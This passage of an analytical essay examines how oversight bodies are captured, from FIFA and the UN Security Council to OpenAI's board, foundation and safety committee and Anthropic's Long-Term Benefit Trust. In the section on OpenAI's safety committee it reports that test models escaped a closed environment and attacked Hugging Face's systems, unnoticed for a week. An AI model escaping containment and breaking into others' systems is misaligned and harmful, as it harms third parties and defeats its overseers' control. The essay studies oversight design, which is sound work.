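The congress had no choice to make in the next two awards. In October 2023 the FIFA Council, which had replaced the executive committee, backed a single plan for 2030 with matches in Europe, Africa and South America. FIFA's rules on rotating between continents then left only Asia and Oceania eligible for 2034, and the council gave their associations less than four weeks to come forward. Saudi Arabia was the only bidder. In December 2024 the congress approved both tournaments together by acclamation. Although the vote had moved to the congress, the smaller council still controlled the agenda, so a captor could concentrate on the council. The congress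 has held only one contested World Cup vote since 2013, which is too few to judge how much harder it is to buy.

### American aid and the Security Council

The Security Council can impose sanctions and authorise wars. Five of its 15 members are permanent, and each of them can veto a resolution. The UN General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms, and they can't serve two terms in a row. A resolution needs nine votes, so even if all five permanent members agree, they need votes from at least four elected members.

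Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, asked whether rotating members receive more foreign aid while they serve. Using data from 1946 to 2001, they compared each developing country's American aid during its years on the council with its aid in other years, allowing for worldwide and regional trends. They compared each country with itself because regional powers win seats more often, which would make a comparison between members and other countries misleading. American aid was 59% higher when a country was on the council. Aid from UN agencies was 8% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

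Vote buying is only one possible reason for the increase. A seat might draw attention to a country's needs, or a country that is becoming more prominent might attract both votes and aid. To separate these explanations, Kuziemko and Werker sorted years by how many New York Times articles mentioned the council, as a measure of how much its votes mattered. If donors are buying votes, aid should rise most in the years with the most coverage. Countries start campaigning for a seat years ahead, so they can't time their terms to coincide with a crisis.

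| Years on the council | Change in American aid, main estimate | Change when years without any aid are left out |
|---|---|---|
| Least in the news | +3% | −41% |
| In between | +61% | +33% |
| Most in the news | +170% | +40% |

The main estimate fits vote buying well, but its size depends on how the analysis treats countries that received nothing. Kuziemko and Werker used logarithms and counted zero aid as $1, which makes a country's first aid payment look like an enormous increase. When they left out the years without aid as a check, the increase in important years fell from 170% to 40%. The contrast between important and quiet years is more robust. Relative to their usual aid, members received about 2.6 times as much in important years as in quiet ones by the main estimate, and about 2.4 times as much in the check. None of the three explanations accounts for the 41% drop in quiet years.

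The timing also points to vote buying. Aid rose in the year a country was elected to the Council, but not in the year before. It peaked in the second year of the term and then fell back close to its earlier level. Kuziemko and Werker put the average gain at $16 million a year, or $45 million in important years. At $45 million each, all ten rotating members together would receive $450 million, which is not much for a government that wants support for a war.

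*Foreign aid funnel?* tested these findings by shuffling the dates on which countries served, to see how often chance alone would produce the increases in aid that a later study had found, and largely confirmed them. Bashir and Lim (2013), in *Misplaced Blame*, were more sceptical of the method. They found that countries did badly, economically and politically, after joining the council even when their aid had not risen. This may be because the election process favours certain countries in ways that researchers have missed, which would also make estimates of extra aid less reliable.

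The most informative test, by Dreher, Lang and colleagues (2021) in *Bilateral or Multilateral?*, uses Security Council members' votes on 2,530 proposed resolutions between 1946 and 2015. Membership alone was associated with about 18% more American aid, but the evidence for this was weak. Members that sided with the United States on every vote in a year received 42% more, while those that disagreed at least once received no more than usual. Loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, where the United States has great influence, were each about 51% larger for members that sided with it on every vote.

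A government that is growing friendlier to the United States might receive more aid and vote with it more often without selling its vote. When Dreher and colleagues controlled for how closely each country's General Assembly votes had matched those of the United States the year before, the estimated increase in aid fell from 42% to 33%. This makes growing friendship a less likely explanation for the whole effect. But it doesn't show that aid changed any country's vote, because the United States might reward countries that would have supported it anyway.

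Dreher and colleagues also found that, among council members that voted loyally, those already friendly to the United States tended to get American aid, while less friendly ones got loans from the IMF or the World Bank. They argue that American voters would object to aid for an unfriendly government but rarely notice who influenced an international loan. One congressman said that the United States unblocked a $140 million World Bank loan to China immediately after the council authorised force against Iraq in November 1990. China could have vetoed that resolution but abstained.

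A government may want more than the nine votes it needs. Dreher and colleagues cite research showing that unanimous resolutions raise American public support for using force by six to ten percentage points. In the vote-buying models, a buyer seeks a broad majority because it makes each vote cheaper, but here the extra votes are valuable in themselves.

Aid may also influence elections to the Security Council's rotating seats, where a candidate needs the votes of two thirds of the much larger General Assembly. *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (Uzonyi, 2025) found that countries giving more aid were more likely to win. When the Netherlands ran in 1998, it handed out laminated cards showing how much aid it gave. But generous countries may win because others think they will be good members, so the correlation doesn't prove that they buy their seats.

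### When two buyers compete

Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States reportedly promised rewards to rotating members of the Security Council that supported it, while France lobbied them to refuse. Morocco and South Africa also competed for the same FIFA votes. According to the charges against Blazer, the price rose from $1 million for one vote to $10 million for three. We can't tell from one case whether competition caused the rise, but a well-known model explains why it might.

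*Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) models a contest in which one buyer makes offers first and a rival then gets a last chance to win members back. Suppose a committee has five members who don't care how they vote, approval takes three votes, and the rival will spend up to W to prevent it. Members whom the first buyer hasn't paid will join the rival for almost nothing. If the first buyer pays only three members, the rival has to win back just one of them, so the first buyer must pay each of them W. If the first buyer pays more members, the rival has to win back more of them.

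| Members the first buyer pays | Members the rival must win back | Payment to each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | W | 3W |
| 4 | 2 | W/2 | 2W |
| 5 | 3 | W/3 | 5W/3 |

If the rival's budget, W, is $3 million, buying three votes costs $9 million and buying all five costs $5 million. A single decision maker would cost $3 million, because the first buyer only has to match the rival's budget once. The committee therefore costs two thirds more than one person. But a buyer with no rival could sometimes buy a committee for less than one person, or even for free.

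Enlarging the committee further raises the first buyer's cost only slightly. Under majority rule, the cost for n members is 2n/(n + 1) times W, which is 1.8W for nine members and never reaches 2W. The voting threshold matters more. If approval takes four votes out of five, a first buyer who wants approval must spend 2.5W, and under unanimity 5W. A first buyer who wants to block approval would spend only 1.25W with the four-vote threshold and W under unanimity, the same as for a single official.

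Paying everybody is cheapest only if members care little about how they vote. Suppose each member needs $4 million just to overcome their own objections to voting yes. With W still at $3 million, buying a bare majority of three costs $21 million, while buying all five costs $25 million. A single official with the same objections would cost $7 million. Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, found a mistake in Groseclose and Snyder's general condition for when bare majorities are cheapest, and they accepted the correction. The five-member calculation doesn't rely on that condition.

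A committee can be captured even when it costs more to buy than a single official. Suppose the first buyer has $4 million and the rival has $3 million. The first buyer could afford a single official but not the committee of five indifferent members, so it makes no offer. The rival can then buy the decision it wants from the committee for almost nothing.

The result also depends on the rival having only one chance to respond. In *Vote Buying*, Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky (2004) let both buyers keep raising their offers, and let a buyer who is outbid for one member's vote spend the money on another. If members hardly care how they vote, the buyer with the larger budget wins and pays very little, because the poorer one knows it would lose and doesn't compete. In that case, a committee offers no more protection than a single official. When members do care about their own votes, adding 50 cents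 to a buyer's budget helps it roughly as much as a one-dollar increase in how much the median member values voting for its side.

### Rivals courting an international AI body

Suppose an international committee had to approve the release of the most powerful AI models. The government of the country where a model was developed might want it approved, while a rival government wanted it refused. Each would have to outbid the other and would have a reason to expose the other's offers. Groseclose and Snyder's model suggests that a committee would then be harder to buy than a single director, provided neither side could easily outspend the other.

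The same governments might agree on other questions, such as keeping inspections of their own data centres weak. The committee would then in effect face a single captor, as European regulators did when mobile operators wanted the same thing, and it could again be cheap to buy. Rivalry between the parties is therefore a poor substitute for other protections, because it may disappear on the rules that matter most to all of them.

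If the members were governments, a buyer might offer advanced chips, access to computing power or a development loan. Such deals are often legal and have other purposes, so a ban on bribes would miss most of them. Publishing each member's votes would help buyers, but it would also let researchers compare the votes with later deals, as Dreher and colleagues did with aid.

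## OpenAI's board and the research on company boards

Shareholders rely on a company's board of directors to set the chief executive's pay and dismiss them if necessary, but the chief executive usually has some say in who joins the board. This often puts a chief executive in a better position to win over the board than a country bidding for the World Cup, which has to win over voters chosen by other people.

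In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days he had returned, and most of the directors who had removed him had left the board. A single case can't show how boards normally behave, but economists have studied thousands of more ordinary ones.

### Directors who joined after the chief executive

*Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) calls a director co-opted if they joined the board after the chief executive took office. Such directors may feel loyal to the person who helped bring them in. American stock exchanges reduced chief executives' role in nominations after 2002, but chief executives still approved the list of candidates, and shareholders almost always elected everyone on it.

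The data cover companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American listed companies, from 1996 to 2010. The average board had about ten members. Of these, 69% were independent, meaning that they didn't work for the company or have close ties to it, and 47% were co-opted, meaning that they joined after the chief executive took over. Only about 34% were independent and not co-opted. A board could therefore have a large majority of independent directors even though most of its members had some reason to side with the chief executive.

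Coles and colleagues first looked at whether boards dismissed chief executives whose companies did badly. Companies rarely admit to a dismissal, so they counted any chief executive who left before the age of 60 as forced out, which happened in 2.5% of cases a year. They then related these departures to how the company's shares had performed against the market over the previous year.

| Share of directors who are co-opted | Rise in the chance of a forced departure when the shares do 10 points worse |
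|---|---|
| Average | 13% |
| One standard deviation (32 points) above average | 5% |
| All of them | 1% |

These are relative increases. If the chance of a forced departure is normally 2.5%, a rise of 13% brings it to only 2.8%. So even an average board reacted mildly to a bad year, and a fully co-opted board hardly reacted at all.

The estimates don't show that co-opted boards dismiss fewer chief executives overall. When a company's shares kept pace with the market, forced departures were more common if its board had more co-opted directors. This pattern may be a by-product of comparing different years at the same company, since a dismissal comes at the end of a chief executive's tenure, when the board has had the most time to fill up with new directors.

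Chief executives were also paid more when more of their directors were co-opted. Pay was about 22% higher with a fully co-opted board than with no co-opted directors, and an increase of one standard deviation in the co-opted share was associated with about 7% more pay, or $345,000 a year. The extra pay doesn't seem to have been compensation for taking more risk, because these chief executives' wealth was no more closely tied to the share price.

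The usual count of independent directors did not explain chief executives' pay or how boards responded to poor performance. Independent directors who had joined after the chief executive behaved much like other co-opted directors. When more of the independent directors had joined before the chief executive, pay was lower and dismissals were more closely tied to poor performance.

These findings don't prove that co-option weakens oversight, because a successful chief executive might stay longer, earn more and see more new directors arrive. To address this, Coles and colleagues removed the part of co-option explained by the chief executive's time in office. Co-option was still linked to pay, but its link to dismissals held only in their simpler analysis and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.195) once they accounted for the effects of other board features on dismissals.

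They also used a rule change that was meant to make boards more independent. From 2002 the stock exchanges required a majority of independent directors, and companies that fell short added new ones, who counted as co-opted because they joined under the sitting chief executive. The results were broadly similar.

*The bright side of co‐opted boards* mainly disputes how these findings should be interpreted. It confirms that pay and dismissals depend less on performance when more of the independent directors are co-opted, but it also links co-opted boards to more innovation. It attributes the innovation to managers taking more worthwhile risks when one bad result won't get them fired. Shareholders might welcome that, but it is less reassuring if the board is supposed to protect the public, because a chief executive who feels safe may also take risks that could harm other people.

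### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it restructured to raise money from investors, but the nonprofit's board kept control of the whole organisation. In November 2023 that board had six members. Three worked for OpenAI: Altman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and Greg Brockman, who chaired the board. The other three were independent and held no shares: the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, and Helen Toner, who worked at a research centre at Georgetown University. Assuming that Altman and Brockman would have voted against Altman's removal, a majority required the votes of all four other members.

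On Friday, November 17, the board announced that Altman was leaving because he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (OpenAI, 2023). It gave no examples. The board also removed Brockman as chair, though it expected him to stay at the company. It made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

Investors had no formal way to reverse the decision. Fortune (2023) reported that they had little leverage, although some considered suing. Microsoft had invested $13 billion, and late on Sunday its chief executive, Satya Nadella, put pressure on the board by announcing that he was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI laboratory. Earlier that evening, OpenAI's board had told employees that it was replacing Murati with a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear.

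On Monday employees signed a letter threatening to quit and follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board resigned. About 500 had signed when the letter became public, along with Murati and, more surprisingly, Sutskever, according to Reuters' *OpenAI staff threaten to quit unless board resigns* (2023). By the end of the day 747 of the 770 employees had signed, as The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported, and only three directors were still refusing to resign. Investors kept trying to bring Altman back, and Microsoft indicated that it wouldn't object, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*.

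The directors gave in late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive, and Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* notes that D'Angelo was the only member to keep his seat. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers took the third seat. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, along with three new directors.

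### An overpowered board or a bad decision

The new board set up a special committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out what had happened. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's report (OODA Loop, 2024).

According to OpenAI's summary, the board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the old board was entitled to dismiss Altman and described its reasons accurately, but that his conduct didn't require dismissal. The board acted quickly, without warning important partners, holding a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It expected the dismissal to reduce the company's management problems and didn't foresee the upheaval.

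One reading is that the people the board was supposed to oversee overpowered it. The other is that four directors made a drastic decision, couldn't explain it, and lost the support of almost everyone it affected. The review supports the second reading, at least on the board's own conduct. A board that had investigated first and published its evidence might have kept more employees on its side.

But the directors gave in because the company was about to lose nearly all its staff, not because anyone had weighed the evidence. Altman had been back for 17 days when the special committee hired WilmerHale. The same threat might have worked even if the directors' reasons for dismissing him had been excellent. The board had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive, but it could use that power only if the employees accepted the decision.

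Whether this was capture depends partly on what the employees wanted. Carpenter and Moss's test requires intentional action by the party under supervision. Employees who sincerely thought the board was wrecking their company were Altman's allies, and they had their own jobs to protect. Signing the letter didn't necessarily mean trusting Altman. Murati and Sutskever both signed it. Murati testified that Altman had undermined her and didn't always tell the truth, in the 2026 trial of a lawsuit against the company by Elon Musk, one of its founders. Sutskever said he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The jury sided with OpenAI, as KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported, but the case was about the company's turn towards profit, not about whether the board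 had been right in 2023.

Nobody tried to stop a dangerous model during the crisis, so we don't know whether employees would have rebelled against such an attempt too. Still, trust and safety are hard to separate. The board complained that Altman's lack of candour made its job harder, and directors who can't rely on what the chief executive tells them can't judge the company's safety work either.

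Having several directors gave the board little protection against this kind of pressure. The employees' threat to leave endangered the whole company, so it reached every director at once, and a single overseer would have faced it too. The employees also gave up very little by making the threat because, as in the models of vote buying by threats, they didn't have to carry it out once the directors gave in. Microsoft's offer made the threat credible, because employees could leave without giving up their work or their colleagues.

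### The foundation and the company it controls

OpenAI later proposed to end the nonprofit's control of its business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, objected, and OpenAI agreed to a compromise that took effect on October 28, 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it and received 26% of the shares.

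The foundation controls the company through a class of shares called Class N. Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), only the foundation's board may appoint the company's directors, and it may also remove them. The company needs the foundation's written consent to change its mission, sell the business or create other shares that can vote on directors. The agreement stays in force until both sides agree in writing to end it.

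Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the change. If each share carried one vote and the foundation voted its 26% against a removal, the removal would need the votes of about 90% of the other shares. Even if it succeeded, the foundation could appoint the replacement. Investors would therefore find it hard to take over the board by voting, though in 2023 they influenced it without votes.

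The main weakness is that the foundation and the company share most of their directors. Someone on both boards who used the foundation's power to dismiss company directors would be dismissing a close colleague or themselves. The agreement requires these directors to take annual training on their different duties, but the company's own compliance chief provides part of it. The foundation's board may also give up its Class N shares, so the same people could surrender control as foundation directors and gain from it as company directors.

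The attorneys general made OpenAI slightly reduce the overlap between its two boards. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists one of the conditions as having at least two foundation directors who are not on the company's board within a year. The first was Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning who joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, according to OpenAI (2024). In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed two more directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but they also joined the company's board, and each runs a company that is an OpenAI customer.

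The second was Paul Christiano, whom the OpenAI Foundation appointed in September 2026, about a month before the deadline. Christiano led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human interests from 2017 to 2021 and has since worked on testing models for CAISI, a US government body. He can attend the company's board meetings but not vote. He kept his government job, where he will recuse himself from anything involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

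Most of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies, and Coles and colleagues learned little from counting independent directors anyway. OpenAI's board scores very badly on their own measure, because only D'Angelo kept his seat through the crisis and every other outside director, including Kolter and Christiano, joined when Altman returned or later. The measure may be too harsh here, because it assumes that the chief executive influenced each choice, and the attorneys general insisted on directors with no seat on the company's board. It also comes from ordinary listed companies, none of which had OpenAI's structure.

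The table sets out who has to agree before anyone can use each power.

| Power | Whose consent it needs | Known use by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint a company director | Foundation's board | Yes, most recently in July 2026 |
| Remove a company director | Foundation's board, or two thirds of shareholders' votes | None |
| Change the company's mission | Company and foundation, with 21 days' notice to California's attorney general | None |
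| Give up the Class N shares | Foundation's board | None |
| Approve a release under OpenAI's safety framework | Chief executive or someone he designates | Routine |
| Delay or halt a release | Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | Two formal requests for a delay |

California's attorney general can go to court if the foundation neglects its duties, but he only gets advance notice of major changes and cannot veto them. Nearly everything that could restrain the company therefore needs the consent of the foundation's board or one of its committees. Anthropic, by contrast, lets a separate trust choose most of its directors.

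The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes Robert Weissman, a consumer advocate, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman suggests that the nonprofit's board did once try to use its power, but the attempt failed in less than a week, which is the best evidence for Weissman's pessimism.

### Who can stop a release

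The company's directors may weigh profit against the mission in most decisions, but on safety and security they may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. How much protection this rule gives depends on what counts as a safety and security decision. A commentary in Fortune (2026) points out that the company's articles of incorporation don't define the term.

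The Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs, belongs to the foundation. It reviews how the company develops and releases models, and it can require changes or halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own standards. Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and must receive everything the company's directors receive.

*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for judging whether a model is safe to release. An internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides. So the person with perhaps the most to gain from a release normally makes the first decision, and the committee has to intervene to stop the release.

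How easily it can do that depends on a contract that OpenAI hasn't published. The agreement with California promises the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety, which suggests that a release needs its consent. The agreement also describes a power to halt releases, which suggests that they go ahead unless the committee objects. The difference matters most if the committee has an even number of members. OpenAI had named four by October 2025, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), and Christiano would make five if the others have stayed.

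Suppose the committee decides by majority, and each member has an independent 20% risk of being captured by someone who wants a release. All the members who aren't captured oppose it. The table shows the chance that the release goes ahead.

| Members | Release goes ahead unless a majority objects | Release needs a majority's approval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18.1% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 5.8% |

If a decision goes ahead unless a majority of the committee objects, capturing two of four members is enough to prevent an objection, and adding a fifth member cuts the risk by about two thirds. If a decision needs the approval of a majority, four members are safer than five, because the captor needs three votes in either case and has fewer people to get them from. Christiano's appointment could therefore have made the committee harder or easier to capture, depending on the rule, apart from any effect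 of his own qualities as a member.

The committee has used some of its power. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had twice "formally requested a delay" of a model, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said that nobody had pushed back. We don't know which models these were, how long the delays lasted or whether they came before the restructuring. Lévesque (2026) argues in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that leading AI companies always end up putting financial interests first, whatever their legal structure. The two requested delays are evidence against "always", but delaying a model for a few days costs a company far less than abandoning it.

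A committee also has to know when to intervene. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), and the company took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. Responders at OpenAI had noticed suspicious activity in June but advised that the test didn't need to stop.

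OpenAI hasn't said whether the committee knew about the earlier warning signs. The committee's power to halt releases would not have prevented the attack, because the company hadn't released these models. Its right to review how OpenAI develops models could have helped, but only if someone had told the committee about the problem. Kolter's right to see what the company's directors see helps little if the directors don't know about the problem either.

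Not For Private Gain found no sign that the foundation employs anyone to help oversee the company, so the committee's part-time members seem to rely largely on what the company tells them. The company's reports could therefore be a source of common-cause capture, although OpenAI has since given outside assessors access too. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the foundation as a grantmaking organisation. If other directors share that view, they may not expect the foundation to challenge the company.

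The committee also works with standards that OpenAI writes and can change. In August 2026, OpenAI decided that its Astra model might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability, but its framework specified no safeguards for models at that level. The company paused some training and promised to update the framework. Until it did, the committee had no published standard for judging the company's precautions.

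The foundation has a financial incentive to favour speed. It owns shares and has the right to receive more if their price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee's decisions on releases. The committee's members wouldn't receive the money themselves, but they might still hesitate to delay a product whose success would pay for medical research. This incentive applies to every member, and nobody has to offer it as they would a bribe.

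A long halt to an important model would be a much harder test for the committee than the delays Kolter described. Employees and investors could again lose a great deal of money, and a rival could again offer the staff jobs. The attorneys general could now take the foundation to court for giving in, which nobody threatened to do in 2023. But the directors who dismissed Altman held out for only four days, and a court case takes months, so the pressure could succeed long before a court ruled.

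## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a committee of up to five people who can appoint and remove four of the seven directors of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. The trustees own no Anthropic shares and don't sit on its board. At OpenAI, by contrast, most of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company it controls.

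Anthropic set up the Trust in 2023 and kept its full terms private for three years. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translation of a Wall Street Journal article, still called the Trust opaque on October 22. Four days later, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) lists the trust agreement among the contracts in the filing. The shares began trading in November.

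### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for the sale, describes five classes of shares. Only one was for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

| Class | Who holds it | What the holders vote on | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes | Yes |
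| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| T | The Trust | Electing and removing four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

The general vote fills the other three board seats, so the founders can choose those directors if they agree. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that selling more Class A shares doesn't dilute the founders' 50.1%. If most of the founders can't agree, their votes generally follow the split among Class A holders. A bare majority of Class A votes, about 25% of the total, could then decide the question. A yes-or-no vote among seven founders can't tie, but it could once one of them leaves. The chief executive, Dario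 Amodei, also votes the shares of two charities, and those votes would matter most in such a split.

Amazon and Google are two of Anthropic's largest outside owners, with 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Both hold nonvoting shares, so neither can take over the board in the most obvious way, by voting its shares.

### How trustees get and keep their seats

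Anthropic says that its board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then, trustees have chosen their successors by majority vote, and Zinner adds that they must first notify the board's nominating committee. Terms last one year, and trustees can renew them without limit. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust* that trustees are paid for their time but receive no share of the profits.

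If the same majority decides on renewals, short terms would let three captured trustees replace both dissenters within a year. But short terms also mean that a trustee who wants to stay depends on colleagues, not on the chief executive.

By October 2026, the global health executive Neil Buddy Shah was the only one of the original five trustees still serving (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). One of the five seats was empty, and the other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis and joined the trust in July; and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs, who had just joined.

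Anthropic's management has some contact with this process. When Anthropic announced Fontaine's appointment, it said that trustees choose new members "in consultation with Anthropic". The nominating committee that receives notice of new trustees also includes Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario Amodei's sister. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company". Anthropic qualifies because the Trust elects most of the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the company used the exemption to seat her on the committee. The Trust's power to elect most of the board, which is meant to keep the board independent of management, therefore also allows a manager to help with nominations.

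The trustees can ignore any objection from management. But management, unlike the public, is notified of a candidate while there is still time to argue against them.

A trustee's move to Anthropic is a stronger reason for concern. In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, left the Trust to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. Like the communications commissioner who went to Comcast, Cuéllar may have acted with complete independence while in office, and there is no evidence to the contrary. But the ban on owning shares doesn't prevent a trustee from hoping for a job at the company. A waiting period before trustees could work there would address this problem more directly.

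### How many people a captor would need

The table assumes that trustees choose directors by majority vote, as they do new trustees.

| Whom the captor wins over | Fewest people | What the captor gains |
|---|---|---|
| Trustees | 3 of 5 | Four directors and the choice of future trustees |
| Directors | 4 of 7 | The board's decisions |
| Founders and one director | 4 of 7 founders and 1 of the Trust's directors | A board majority, if the three other directors follow the founders |
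| Founders and employees | 4 of 7 founders and enough employees | The power to overrule the Trust |
| The chief executive | Perhaps 1 | Any decision that nobody has to take to the board |

An outsider, such as a government or a rival company, would probably find the trustees the most efficient target. If each trustee has an independent 20% risk of capture, as in the earlier examples, the chance that a majority of five is captured is only 5.8%.

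The Trust's main job, however, is to check management, which already has two board seats, held by Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board. If the third director elected by the general vote sides with them, they need only one of the Trust's four directors to win a vote. If each of those four has an independent 20% chance of siding with management, the chance that at least one does is 59%, so the four can reliably outvote management only if they are all very hard to sway. The Trust could replace a director who sided with management, but perhaps not before the board had acted.

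Vacancies make this worse. In April 2026 the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board, and Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees now formed a majority. The following month Jay Kreps, another appointee, resigned. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found his seat still empty on October 7. The vacancy left three directors appointed by the Trust and three others, and the charter then in force generally let Anthropic's chief executive break a tie. The Trust's majority had lasted less than seven weeks, and for at least four months afterwards management didn't need to persuade any of the Trust's appointees.

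The Trust was short of members too, with only three between August and October. A captor who wants weak oversight could try to keep seats empty, though nothing suggests that anyone arranged these vacancies, and finding good candidates takes time. Blocking an appointment takes three trustees when there are five but only two when there are four, which makes a block about three times as likely, as in the example of OpenAI's safety committee. Zinner also notes that one of the Trust's four board seats requires an additional approval, so whoever gives that approval could also keep the seat empty by withholding it.

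### Changing the rules

Someone trying to capture the Trust who can't win over the trustees might try to take away their powers. In 2023 Anthropic expected most changes to the Trust to need the agreement of both the trustees and either the board or the stockholders. It also created "failsafe" provisions, which let a large enough majority of stockholders change the Trust without its consent. The required majorities would rise as the Trust gained power.

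An earlier charter, quoted in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, illustrates how high such a threshold can be. It required either 85% of all general votes or separate approval from the founders, the earliest investors, and holders of 75% of the votes attached to later investors' preferred shares.

Since the share sale, the founders have held 50.1% of the general vote, so investors can't form a large majority of those votes without them. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the Trust if employees support them. If that is right, the people the Trust oversees now largely control a safeguard that originally protected investors from the Trust.

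Needing the employees' support is a real obstacle, because a captor couldn't quietly approach so many people. But the employees all depend on the same company, and many would lose money if a safety decision hurt it. At OpenAI, nearly all employees sided with the chief executive within three days. Rijo reports that Anthropic's employees also lose their voting stock if they go to work for a competitor, which leaves the vote with those who haven't.

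Mowshowitz thinks the Trust will matter more as founders leave. Once most of them have left and their special share is gone, the board will split into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. A captor who won every seat up for election would then need two annual elections to gain a majority. This mainly helps against a hostile buyer who has already eliminated the Trust's share, because the general vote fills only three seats while that share exists. It offers little protection against a captured Trust, which could remove its own directors before their terms ended, just as Kennedy ignored the staggered terms of the vaccine committee.

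### Releases that may never reach the board

These votes don't matter for decisions that management can take alone. Popular AI, citing the prospectus, notes that trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They therefore can't stop a release themselves and would have to rely on directors to do it, or replace those who refused.

The prospectus doesn't appear to require any release decision to go to the board. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen an explicit mandate of that kind. When it announced the Trust, Anthropic wrote that it expected the board to make "the decisions of consequence", but directors can't enforce an expectation. OpenAI's arrangement is stronger on paper, because its Safety and Security Committee has written authority to halt a release.

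Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Trust appointed both to the board. If the two disagree, the committee has no majority.

Anthropic must notify the Trust of actions that could significantly change the company. The examples that loops found in the charter before the share sale were transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring most of the company's shares. Neither covers an ordinary product release or an internal warning about a model's behaviour. If trustees learn about such things mainly from management, even honest, well-paid trustees who are impossible to bribe could fail to know when to act. Reports from Anthropic's outside evaluators may help, as the next section explains.

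Financial pressure could also affect the whole board at once. Google can make part of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, according to Rijo, so a long delay to an important model might lose Anthropic funding as well as sales. Zinner cautions that having such rights doesn't show that a supplier has used them to influence Anthropic. The company raised about $117 billion from its share sales, which should make it less dependent on any one backer for now.

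### Overseers whom the founders helped choose

Frazier called choosing five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, and Frazier thought this might either preserve Anthropic's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

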